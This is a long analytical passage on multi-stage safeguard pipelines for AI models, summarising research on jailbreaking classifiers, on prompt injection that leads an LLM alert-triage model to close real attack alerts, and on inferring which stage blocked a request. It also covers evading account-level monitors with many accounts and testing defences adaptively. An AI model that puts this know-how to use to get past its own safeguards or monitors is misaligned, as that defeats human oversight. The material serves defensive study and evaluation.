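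The penalty did not keep attackers out either. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers of the older system, with its separate checks, found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. By the testers' own estimate, this took an average of 27 hours. Against the exchange classifier they found one, which took 100 hours. Reading the prompt and response together made such jailbreaks rarer and slower to find, but at least one input strategy still met all the demands at once.

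The two-stage cascade that followed shows how easily S can appear empty in a test when it isn't. No tester in the paid programme found one jailbreak that got answers to all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model gives. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The two GPQA results are also weak evidence for predicting the next attack. Neither attack used a disguise that only someone with the prompt could decode, and a response check that reads only the answer can't decode that kind. A more capable model might also lose less accuracy when writing in disguise, so this protection could weaken as models improve, even if the detectors stayed the same.

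How much a stage hinders the attacker depends on what the detector responds to. An attacker can get past a detector that reacts to suspicious phrasing by rephrasing, and loses nothing by doing so. But if the detector reacts to the substance of the answer, hiding that substance tends to make the answer harder for the model to write and for the attacker to use. If two detectors miss old attacks at the same rate, the one that reacts to substance is the better one to add.

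### What the attacker can write to

A stage may also be hard to fool because the attacker can't change what it reads. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a different kind of pipeline, which looks for break-ins on a large company's computers. He simulated the company's systems, basing them on Google's published descriptions of its own, and injected 26 types of attack. Detectors pick out suspicious events, a second stage combines them into alerts about particular people, machines or programs, and a language model decides which alerts a human analyst should see.

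The model here is meant to close false alarms, so it acts as the second stage of an escalation rule and can only remove flags. When Canale let it judge every alert, it closed about 90% of the false ones. It also closed many real ones, so 31% to 44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected no longer appeared in the analysts' queue at all.

An attacker could make this worse, because some of the log entries the model reads contain text that the attacker wrote. Canale simulated an attacker who adds text to those entries, sees only whether the model closes the alert, and tries again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, closed the alerts for 19 of 46 attacks without any added text. The attacker got 22% of the others closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4, a much stronger model, closed 4 of 28 without added text. The attacker got 17% of the rest closed on the first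 attempt and no more within four. Canale had instructed the models to treat every field as untrusted data, but that didn't prevent the successful attacks, which gave plausible explanations and contained no instructions for a model to ignore.

His remedy was to limit what the model can decide. In the full pipeline, rare and severe signals go straight to analysts, and so does any alert that the earlier stages give a risk score of 0.9 or higher. The model receives only the remaining alerts, and can close one only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. For high-risk alerts, this replaces an escalation rule with something close to a blocking rule, because no later stage can cancel the flag.

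In three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of those, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and 25 depended on it. With Gemini 4 as the model, all 25 still reached analysts, and false alarms fell from 17.8 a day to 5.8. The adaptive attacker then targeted seven of the 25. Twice it got the model to close the targeted alert, but in both cases the attack had also set off another alert that the attacker couldn't reach, so all seven attacks stayed in the queue.

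Seven attempts are so few that an attacker who succeeded a third of the time would still fail on all of them about 6% of the time, and this attacker was a small model with a limited budget. On three new periods, the pipeline's model missed four attacks without anyone trying to mislead it. The policy also helps only with attacks that the earlier stages catch. The full pipeline detected 88% of the attacks whose types Canale had used when tuning the rules, but only 17% of those whose types he had held back, so an attacker with a new method may not need to mislead the model.

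Within a single exchange, the detectors around a chatbot have no input comparable to the alerts that Canale's attacker couldn't reach. The attacker writes everything the prompt check reads, and the prompt shapes the response, the whole exchange and the model's activations. The attacker's influence on some of these is less direct, which gives some protection.

A chatbot's developer can copy the other half of his design, though, by making some first-stage flags impossible for later stages to override. Anthropic's production system does this only partly, because the activation probe's score counts towards the final average, but a low enough score from the second classifier can outweigh it. If a very high probe score blocked the exchange outright, the second classifier could not outweigh it, but the system would also refuse some exchanges that the second stage would have allowed.

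## What a refusal reveals about which stage blocked the request

An attacker without a copy of a pipeline's detectors can still learn about them by sending requests and reading the responses. How much the attacker learns depends partly on whether a refusal shows which stage blocked the request.

### Separability and opacity

Separability is the extent to which an attacker can query the stages individually or tell which one blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish three levels. With separable access, the attacker can run each detector alone on any text. With semi-separable access, every request has to go through the whole pipeline, but the attacker can work out which stage blocked it, perhaps from differences in refusal wording or response time. With inseparable access, the attacker learns only whether the pipeline as a whole answered.

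Attackers can't realistically query every component of a commercial pipeline separately, since anyone who could run the model by itself would have no detectors to get past. But developers sometimes offer a detector as a separate service, as OpenAI does with its Moderation API.

Opacity concerns how much the attacker can see of any one stage. An attacker who has a detector's weights can calculate how each change to a text would alter its score. One who sees only the scores can still make progress, because a fall from 0.97 to 0.91 shows that a change helped even if the detector still flags the text. One who sees only the verdict can't tell that such a change helped. A pipeline can hide its weights and scores and still reveal which stage blocked a request, for example by returning only "blocked by the prompt check".

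### Three thousand tries or a billion

Suppose a pipeline has three stages, and a random attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past each. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be those chances. The average number of tries needed is

one stage at a time: 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ = 3,000

all stages at once: 1/(p₁ × p₂ × p₃) = 1,000,000,000

At one try a second, 3,000 tries take 50 minutes and a billion take about 32 years. A fourth stage would add 1,000 tries to the smaller total and multiply the larger by 1,000. An attacker with semi-separable access needs only the smaller total, because they can get past the first stage that blocks before working on the next.

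The total of 3,000 holds only if the attacker can keep whatever got past one stage while changing something else to get past another. A lock with three dials that each click at the right number is easy to open because turning one dial doesn't move the others. Changes to a prompt may not be independent in this way. If every change aimed at the second stage undid what had worked on the first, knowing which stage had blocked the request wouldn't help, and the total would be a billion again. McKenzie and colleagues saw a mild version of this when the parts of their attack interfered with one another and made the guarded model's answers less useful.

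The figure of a billion tries assumes that the stages err independently, but the guard models in the CASCADE study did not. If one in ten of the attempts that pass the first stage also pass the second, and one in ten of those pass the third, the average falls to 100,000 tries. If every attempt that passes the first stage also passes the others, the average falls to 1,000, and separability makes no difference.

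Both totals also assume that the attacker guesses blindly against the real service. An attacker who first practises on a similar pipeline may need only a few tries at the real one. Monitoring failed requests is also a defence, because an operator may notice thousands of them long before one succeeds.

### FAR.AI's test pipeline

McKenzie and colleagues built FAR.AI's open-source pipeline to test these ideas. It guarded Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, with two smaller models, one checking prompts and the other checking responses. The pipeline refused 15% of the benign queries it was tested on, but some of those queries were of a kind that models often refuse by mistake, so it would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary traffic.

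The best classifier tested was Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model with 9 billion parameters, prompted with a few worked examples. It beat ShieldGemma, which Google built from the same model specifically to detect harmful content. With Gemma 2 as both classifiers, three published static attacks had a 0% success rate on ClearHarm, a set of questions about weapons that have no harmless use. Each attack had between 40 and 1,000 attempts at every question.

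An attack built for the pipeline, using semi-separable access and verdicts without scores, succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm's questions, the best result from four versions. An attack developed on a stand-in pipeline succeeded on 33%. This second result represents an attacker who can't tell which stage of the target blocked a request. However, McKenzie and colleagues saved time by checking individual stages of the target when choosing which version to use, so the access wasn't fully inseparable.

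The difference between 71% and 33% is therefore only a rough guide to how much protection comes from hiding which stage blocked a request. The attack that reached 71% also used 507 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, while the one that reached 33% used 15. A longer search on a better stand-in might have narrowed the gap.

The pipeline still gave partial protection, since even the 71% attack succeeded less often than an ordinary static attack on Qwen3-14B without detectors. The test covered only one modest guarded model, and the response check read finished answers instead of scoring them as the model wrote. A streaming check might release the start of a harmful answer before stopping it, but McKenzie and colleagues say the attack developed on their stand-in pipeline would not have worked against a streaming check. They also found weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus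 4 and GPT-5 by working on components separately, so the problem isn't limited to small open models.

### Making refusals look alike

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that a refusal look much the same whether a classifier flagged the conversation or the guarded model declined by itself. For example, the guarded model could write the refusal in both cases. This takes little compute, since a refusal is short and production systems refuse well under 1% of traffic.

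Uniform refusals would, however, make pipelines harder for outsiders to study. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how many of a pipeline's refusals came from its guard model. They could separate these exactly from the guarded model's own refusals because the guard replaced each blocked answer with a fixed sentence. In one test with disguised requests, the guard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100, and the guarded models refused another 34 to 44 themselves. An operator could record the source of each refusal in private logs, but an outside researcher who saw only uniform refusals might credit the guard with all of them.

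Similar wording also isn't enough to hide which stage blocked a request. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, warns of the same problem on login pages, where a site may show identical error pages but attach different status codes to them. In a streaming pipeline, the point where the text stops is another clue, because if an answer breaks off halfway, the prompt check can't have stopped it. To hide that, the operator would have to hold back all text until every check had finished, which would slow the service for everyone.

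Combining the detectors' scores before acting on them may work better than disguising which detector blocked a request. Anthropic's production system averages its two stages' scores, so a refusal doesn't show which score was higher, whatever its wording.

### Running every stage after a flag

A prompt check can block a request immediately, while a response check has to wait for an answer, so the time a refusal takes can reveal which stage blocked the request. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend running every stage even after an earlier one has flagged the request. OWASP gives the same advice for logins, because a site that skips the password check for unknown usernames responds to them faster and so reveals which usernames exist.

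Under a blocking rule, the extra computation depends on how often the early stages flag something. The version of Anthropic's separate checks that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.073% of production traffic, so writing and discarding an answer to each of those requests would add less than 0.1% to the model's computation if they were of average length. The operator would also be generating harmful text, which a programming error like the one in Sharma and colleagues' trials could then release.

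Escalation rules are harder to disguise because they save compute by not running every stage on every request. If the second stage causes a visible delay, the attacker can tell which requests the first stage flagged, including those that are later answered. The operator could hide this by running the second stage on all traffic, but in Anthropic's production system that would mean running it about 18 times as often. A second stage that kept pace with the model's writing would avoid the delay without having to run more often.

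Equal processing doesn't guarantee equal timing either, because answer lengths and network delays vary. An attacker can average out random delays by repeating a request. McKenzie and colleagues cite the history of timing attacks on encryption as evidence that fully inseparable access is hard to achieve.

### Keeping safeguard models private

Neither of those measures stops an attacker who develops attacks on a substitute model. To make that harder, McKenzie and colleagues recommend keeping the safeguard models private, along with any closely related models that the developer might otherwise release openly or offer as a moderation service. They also suggest training the safeguard models on private data, or starting from a base model that nobody outside the company has, so that they differ from any model an attacker could obtain.

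Keeping guard models private harms other people. Smaller developers use public guard models because they can't build their own, and researchers use them to find weaknesses that the original developer missed. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, found that many pipelines built from public guard models did badly even against simple static attacks.

The benefit is also uncertain. In FAR.AI's test, the stand-in used a base model from a different company than the target's and much simpler instructions, yet the attack still carried over on a third of the questions. Withholding models closely related to the target would not have prevented that. Using an unusual model or private training data might help more than secrecy alone, but McKenzie and colleagues didn't test either.

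### Is this security through secrecy?

In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. If a key is stolen, the owner can replace it, but a defence that depends on a secret design fails permanently once someone works the design out.

The first two recommendations don't conflict with this rule. A developer could publish a pipeline's full design and still send identical refusals after the same delay. This limits what an attacker learns from each attempt, just as a login page does when it doesn't show whether the username or the password was wrong. MITRE, which catalogues common software weaknesses, considers it a flaw for a login page to show this, but acknowledges that the information may also help ordinary users.

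Keeping the safeguard models private is somewhat like keeping a cryptographic key secret, but it gives weaker protection. Each verdict reveals a little about the detector, whereas a good key can't be guessed from the messages it protects. Attackers may also be able to practise on a similar detector, while a similar key would be useless to them. Training a replacement detector also takes far longer than changing a key. Developers can reasonably expect privacy to make attacks harder, but they should measure a pipeline's strength on the assumption that privacy has failed.

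### What users need to know

People whose harmless requests fail want to know why. OWASP concedes that generic messages confuse legitimate users, who may give up on a site, and suggests deciding whether to use them according to how critical the application is. A forum post, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, describes a researcher who left OpenAI's coding agent working overnight before a deadline. The agent stopped with a notice that mentioned biological research and a programme for approved researchers. When the researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed, the same notice appeared. This is one person's complaint, but it shows that a message can identify the subject and still leave someone unable to continue.

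The best measurements of this trade-off come from work on AI agents, which act through software tools. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models that approve or reject each action an agent proposes. The attacker was an outsider who tampered with what the agent read and could see every rejection message.

| Rejection message | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack |
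|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation, under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation, after training against an attacker who reads it | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Under hand-written rules, explanations helped the attacker much more than the user. Training removed most of that disadvantage, but it changed the guard's decisions as well as its wording. To isolate the effect of the wording, a second comparison kept the trained decision rules and changed only the message. Replacing a fixed message with a trained one raised task completion from 60.1% to 86.1%, while attack success barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.1%. All the trained results come from a single training run, and attackers who prepare against the finished guard may do better.

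The trained messages were useful because the user and the attacker were different people. If a guard rejects a rent payment and explains that the user asked to change only the amount, not the recipient, the agent can correct the payment and the attacker gains nothing. Explaining that a new recipient must appear in two records would instead show the attacker what to forge. A chatbot's developer can't rely on the user and the attacker being different people, because the person asking about a toxin may be the attacker, and any explanation detailed enough to help an honest chemist rephrase a question would also help a dishonest one.

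### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI now name the subject area that led to a block. In November 2026, Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* listed five categories that a classifier refusal can carry, including cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The category comes with a short explanation, such as that the request "could enable cyber harm", but some refusals have no category. Anthropic disclosed less in September 2025, when its guide to streaming refusals showed only the label "refusal".

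Developers can also usually tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal, the distinction McKenzie and colleagues wanted to hide. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifier blocks carry the "refusal" label, while the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* instead says that both carry the same label, but that the category identifies which classifier blocked the request.

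Anthropic does this so that a developer's software can reliably detect a blocked request and automatically send it to another Claude model. Users of the Claude app see a notice when the model switches, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* directs legitimate security and biology researchers to programmes that give approved organisations wider access. Attackers probably learn little from the subject alone, since they know what they asked about. They learn more from being able to distinguish classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. Anthropic partly offsets this by charging for refusals that come before any output in three categories where it measures few false positives. It says the charge is meant to disrupt attempts to get round its safeguards at scale.

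OpenAI also names the subject in some refusals. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a blocked request returns the error "cyber_policy", which can arrive partway through an answer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a response may take longer while an extra check runs, and that a notice about the check doesn't by itself mean they broke the rules. This explanation reassures someone with a harmless question, but the notice also shows an attacker that a request reached a further stage, even when OpenAI goes on to answer it.

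A service can avoid showing a refusal by quietly sending the request to a weaker model. OpenAI did this with suspicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only an early version of its command-line tool notified users of the switch at first, with other products to follow. Until then, someone using another product could have received a weaker model's answer without being notified, although the request logs showed the model's name.

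## Counting attempts across requests

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI safeguards, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* an automated attack that succeeded against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The only feedback the attack used was whether each query was blocked. It took hundreds of thousands of queries against each system, which cost about $330 for Anthropic's and $210 for OpenAI's. But the attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. UK AISI ran it from accounts exempt from bans, and acknowledges that repeated flags would probably have got standard accounts closed.

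Hiding which stage blocked a request doesn't help if the attacker only needs to know that it was blocked. UK AISI also thinks that better classifiers alone may not be enough. It recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many requests or accounts. In a pipeline, this is another stage that takes a history of requests as input, and a flag from it typically closes an account. Without this stage, a failed attempt costs the attacker only the price of the query.

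### How many accounts an attack would need

Suppose an attack takes Q queries, the pipeline flags a share r of them, and the operator closes an account after L flags. The attacker then needs about

N = Q × r / L

accounts. With 660,000 queries (the number UK AISI used against Anthropic's classifiers), half of them flagged, and a limit of 100 flags, that comes to 3,300 accounts, each lasting 200 queries. The flag rate and the limit here are hypothetical.

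| Share of queries flagged | Closed after 10 flags | Closed after 100 flags | Closed after 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33,000 accounts | 3,300 | 330 |
| 10% | 6,600 | 660 | 66 |
| 1% | 660 | 66 | 7 |

If each account cost $1 to open, the 3,300 accounts would cost the attacker $3,300, ten times as much as the queries. At $10 each, they would cost $33,000.

The operator chooses the limit but not the flag rate, which depends on the detectors in the earlier stages. An attacker whose queries those detectors mostly miss needs far fewer accounts. The table assumes a fixed number of queries, but an attacker who tried to avoid flags might need more queries.

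### The cost to harmless users

A strict limit closes the accounts of people whom the detectors flag by mistake. Suppose the pipeline wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, the same as the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system refused in its trial, and that these mistakes fall at random. Someone who sends 1,000 requests a month then gets a false flag about every two months. If a single flag closed an account, 39% of such users would lose theirs within a month. If it took three flags, 1.4% would, and if it took ten, almost nobody would.

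However, some users get more false flags than others. A biologist whose work triggers the detectors on 2% of requests would get about 20 flags a month at the same rate of use. A limit of ten flags would almost certainly close that account in the first month, and a limit of 100 in about the fifth.

Letting old flags expire would protect the biologist but would also help a patient attacker. If flags expired after a month, an account could collect 99 every month and stay open. The 330,000 flags in the first example would then take about 280 accounts over a year instead of 3,300.

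According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a customer organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5.

One organisation may have thousands of users behind its account, so OpenAI encourages it to send a stable identifier for each of them. Under the cybersecurity safeguards, an organisation that sends no identifiers may temporarily lose access because of one user. If it sends them, OpenAI may cut off only that user, after human review and warnings. An organisation can appeal to the support team to regain access before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI may also block an individual identifier for what it considers a clear violation, and it says it cannot currently unblock one, so mistakes there are harder to undo.

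### Stateful detection for image classifiers

Counting flags uses only the verdicts of earlier stages. A monitor can also compare the requests themselves. Researchers first tried this on image classifiers, where they call it stateful detection. An attacker who can see only a classifier's answers typically sends thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users rarely do.

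Chen, Carlini and Wagner built the first such defence in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). For each account, the defence stores a compressed description of every picture, produced by a neural network trained to give similar-looking pictures similar descriptions. It compares each new picture with the 50 most similar stored ones and flags it if its average distance from them is too small. The threshold would flag 0.1% of ordinary training pictures. Each detection closes the account, so the number of detections is the number of accounts an attacker would need.

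Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one set off an average of 288 detections and the other 6,377. Both averaged one detection per 51 queries, the highest rate the defence can reach, because it must collect 50 pictures from a new account before it can judge the next one.

Chen and colleagues then designed attacks against their own defence. The most effective one succeeded 76% of the time and needed about 97 accounts for each altered picture. They also considered an attacker with a single account who somehow knew which queries would trigger detection and held those queries back until the stored pictures expired. If the service kept pictures for 100 hours, one such attack would take over a year. Storage would cost at most 14 cents a month per user.

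Closing an account also shows the attacker that the last picture resembled earlier ones. The designers suggest closing accounts only at fixed query counts, which reveals less about the detector but gives the attacker some extra queries.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker with many accounts who switches to another when one is closed. It therefore compares each picture with everything the service has recently received from any account. It reduces each picture to a short set of codes that barely changes when the picture changes slightly, and rejects any picture whose codes overlap too much with those of an earlier one. It detected four of five attack types within about six queries and the fifth within 40.

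For most attacks, Blacklight flagged more than 90% of the queries, compared with less than 2% for the 2019 defence. That comparison is a little unfair, because a defence that resets after each detection can never flag more than one query in 51. But the difference matters if attackers can easily get new accounts. Against attackers who continued after detection, Blacklight cut the success rate to zero, while the 2019 defence left it between 78% and 100%.

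*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) tested four stateful defences, including these two, with stronger attacks adapted to avoid detection, and found them highly vulnerable. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that a design that maps how each new query relates to earlier ones does better against adaptive attacks. However, they tested their own design, as Chen and colleagues did in their adaptive tests.

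There is a more general reason to expect trouble. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed a simplified defence that flags a picture only if it falls in the same small region as an earlier one. Let q be the chance that an attacker's change moves a picture out of its region, and a the false positive rate. Then

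detection rate ≤ 1 − q(1 − a)

If q is 30% and a is 0.1%, the defence can detect at most about 70% of the altered pictures. Accepting false positives on 10% of harmless pictures would raise that limit only to 73%. Larger regions would reduce q, but more harmless pictures would then share a region. In tests on two collections of a million pictures, Hooda and colleagues found the same trade-off, which worsened as the attacker's queries became less alike.

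Some harmless users send nearly identical pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. Business software creates a similar problem for chatbots by sending the same instructions thousands of times with different data.

### Many accounts acting together

Attackers can already run thousands of accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses rival AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Needing 3,300 accounts, as in the example above, would seriously hinder one person but not an operation of that size.

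The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so a per-account limit might not have stopped them. Many of the prompts also looked harmless on their own. Anthropic identified the campaigns by what the accounts had in common, such as payment methods, timing and narrowly repetitive prompts. It says it has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but it doesn't report their miss rate or false positive rate. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. By Anthropic's count, that campaign produced over 13 million exchanges, roughly twenty times as many queries as UK AISI needed against Anthropic's classifiers.

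Identifying these accounts is easier when they are all used for the same purpose. A reseller's network mixes an attacker's requests with those of unrelated customers, so banning every account in it would cut off those customers too.

### Harmful projects made of harmless requests

A count of flags stays at zero when no single request deserves a flag. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for ordinary help with cover letters and interview questions, and only the whole series of requests showed what they were doing.

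Brown and colleagues assembled 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that safety-trained models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When the attacker asked it a series of innocent-looking questions and had a weaker model put the answers together, the pair got 50.6% right. Some of the pair's correct answers will have been lucky guesses, but the weaker model alone did little better than chance.

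Brown and colleagues propose a monitor that reads a user's past requests and responses together and blocks the user once the combined evidence is strong enough. They call the approach promising, but it depends on the user keeping the same account.

The monitor also has to flag misuse in time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on conversations with AI agents. They counted a detection as timely only if the monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. On harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps, the better monitors did well by the usual measure, which ignores timing, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95. But every monitor was poor at flagging those tasks at the right time. These were single conversations that the monitor could read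 as they unfolded, and a project spread over weeks and several accounts would presumably be harder to flag in time.

### Rapid response

Developers can also use a history of attacks to retrain the detectors. In this approach, called rapid response, they watch for new jailbreaks to train on and accept that some will succeed at first.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six types of jailbreak. They took one successful example of each type, had a language model write about 1,000 similar prompts per type, and retrained a prompt check on the results. Averaged over three guarded models, attack success fell more than 240-fold on new prompts of the same types and more than 15-fold on variants that the check hadn't seen. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

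A 15-fold reduction would cut a 60% success rate to 4%. But the researchers fixed the variants in advance, so nobody was searching for a weakness in the retrained check. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. By the time anyone notices the first example, at least one attacker has already received an answer.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied how quickly a detector goes out of date, using jailbreaks that people shared online between February and December 2023. The miss rate of a detector trained on the first month's data rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Weekly retraining cut the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

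Piet and colleagues' detector labelled its own new training examples, and this worked as well as having people label them all. It worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. A detector that confidently misses a completely new attack will label it harmless and then train on the wrong label. They therefore added a second check that tries a suspicious prompt's wording on other questions known to be harmful and checks whether the model answers them. This check missed more jailbreaks overall (4.1% at a false positive rate of 1%), but it found some new kinds that the first had missed. They assumed attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

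UK AISI's attack is harder to counter with rapid response because it is a general way of producing jailbreaks, so blocking one doesn't stop the attacker from producing another. Retraining could still make the attacker start again. With weekly updates, an attacker would have to finish 660,000 queries within the week, or about 65 a minute, and traffic at that rate is easier to notice. UK AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed measures against this attack, but doesn't describe them.

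### Attacks that leave no history

Monitoring can't detect work done outside the service. An attacker who prepares on a stand-in model, as in FAR.AI's test, may send only the finished prompt. To address the same gap in their image defence, Chen and colleagues used a classifier trained to withstand pictures prepared on other models. The training cut the success rate of the simplest attack of this kind from 73.8% to 14.4%, but nearly doubled the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

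A monitor also can't compare past requests from customers whose data the provider doesn't retain. For these customers, OpenAI adds checks that can block individual cybersecurity requests. It says it may also limit their access after repeated suspicious activity, so some counting must be possible without keeping the text. Comparing what many such accounts asked for over several weeks would be much harder.

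The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot count requests or close accounts. UK AISI considers safeguards that depend on controlling access, or on the system around the model, largely infeasible once the weights are public. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Brown and colleagues used an open model for the parts of a task that a guarded model would refuse, so even a provider that monitors every account may see only the harmless parts of a project.

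## How to test a pipeline

An operator choosing between two pipelines needs figures measured in the same way for both. A pipeline reported to stop 99% of attacks could be a strong defence, or the test could have been easy. To interpret that figure, the operator needs to know who attacked the pipeline, how many tries they had and how many harmless requests it refused.

### False positives, attempts and budget

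Adding a stage under a blocking rule makes a pipeline stricter, which by itself lowers the miss rate. In the earlier example, a second detector cut the miss rate from 10% to 1% but raised the false positive rate from 1% to 1.99%. If the scores follow the bell curves described there, lowering a single detector's threshold until it also flagged 1.99% of harmless requests would cut its miss rate to about 6%. The benefit of the second detector is therefore only the drop from 6% to 1%.

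Testers should therefore hold every system to the same false positive rate, measured on the whole pipeline with the same harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues nearly did this. They set the thresholds of their first two systems at the usual 0.1% refusal rate on public chatbot conversations, but for the two-stage cascade they set only the second stage to that rate. Escalation may have lowered the cascade's overall rate further, which would put the cascade at a slight disadvantage in the comparison. Ordinary conversations contain few questions about pathogens, so a test also needs harmless requests on subjects close to the dangerous ones.

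The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. Real success rates usually rise more slowly, because attackers achieve the easy goals early and the hardest ones remain. If the pipeline includes a monitor that closes accounts, the tester should leave it running or report how many accounts it would have closed during the attack.

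An attacker's budget includes money, computing time and skill as well as attempts. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of processors in a day isn't secure in the way that good encryption is. A company deciding whether to release a model may also want to know how much effort an attack takes, in which case the budget is part of the result. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, for example, used more than three times as many queries as all the testers of Anthropic's production system combined.

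### An attacker who knows the pipeline

Tramèr and colleagues recommend treating static attacks as a sanity check and moving those results to an appendix. The CASCADE study used only static attacks. FAR.AI's pipeline stopped every static attack on its weapons questions, but an attack built for the pipeline succeeded on 71% of those questions. Most of the published language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues examined in October 2025 also failed once attackers adapted to them.

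An adaptive test can still be too weak. Tramèr and colleagues say that an attack designed for a defence should nearly always do much better than one that ignores it, and they treat a small difference as a warning. One image defence they studied blends each picture with others before classifying it. Its designers reported 63.4% accuracy under a static attack and about 57% under their adaptive one. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending step in their own attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% that the same classifier scored without the defence.

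Another defence used a separate detector for each category of picture. Its designers knew the whole system and built a sensible attack, but the attack tried to fool several detectors when it needed to fool only one. Correcting the attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11% at a false positive rate of 5%. Testers can easily make the same mistake with a pipeline, by trying to get past a stage that would never have run or by pushing a score far below the threshold when just below would do. The wasted effort makes the pipeline look stronger than it is.

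Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with the simplest attack on the complete defence and adding complexity only if that fails. If one or two components decide the outcome, the tester should concentrate on those. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they attacked, and they conclude that people have to adapt the attack to each defence by hand.

It is hard to know when to stop searching for attacks. For the defence with one detector per category, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the length of the search and restarted it ten times, which lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They took this as evidence that they were close to the true figure, but acknowledged that no such experiment can prove it. Someone testing a chatbot could likewise plot attack success against effort. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final success rate is only a lower limit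 on what an attacker could achieve.

### Testing stages alone and together

Testers learn more if they record every stage's verdict on every attack, even when an earlier stage would have ended the request. They can then calculate how often the second stage misses what the first missed. They should also remove stages one at a time and repeat the attack, which is called an ablation study.

Ablation can show that a component does little, or even does harm. Tramèr and colleagues examined an image defence that deletes many pixels at random, reconstructs the picture and then classifies it. Their attack cut its accuracy from 35% to 15%. The classifier alone still kept about 10%, so most of the remaining protection came from how the designers had trained it. They also tested a version that used adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures. It scored 32%, while adversarial training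 without the defence scored over 40%. The combination probably did worse because the attack used in training was too weak.

Test results can depend heavily on which stages are included, as a small test of a language-model pipeline shows. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, April 2026) describes prompt-shield, an open-source set of detectors for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker slips into text a model reads). One detector looks for changes of writing style within a document. In results added in a July revision, this detector missed all 20 inputs that Munirathinam wrote to escape it, but the full pipeline caught all 20.

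This result is weaker evidence for layers than it looks, because one other detector, a classifier trained to recognise injections by their meaning, flagged all 20 inputs on its own. With that classifier switched off, the rest of the pipeline caught 14. The inputs were also adapted only to the style detector, so the test was static for every other stage. And with so few inputs, a pipeline that catches 83% of such attacks in the long run would still catch all 20 about one time in forty.

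Munirathinam then tested the pipeline on 30 business documents containing injections written in the same tone as the surrounding text. The pipeline caught 22 of them (73%) and flagged 2 of 20 clean documents. The classifier that had caught everything was off for this test, so the detection rate should be compared with the earlier 14 out of 20 (70%), which is nearly the same.

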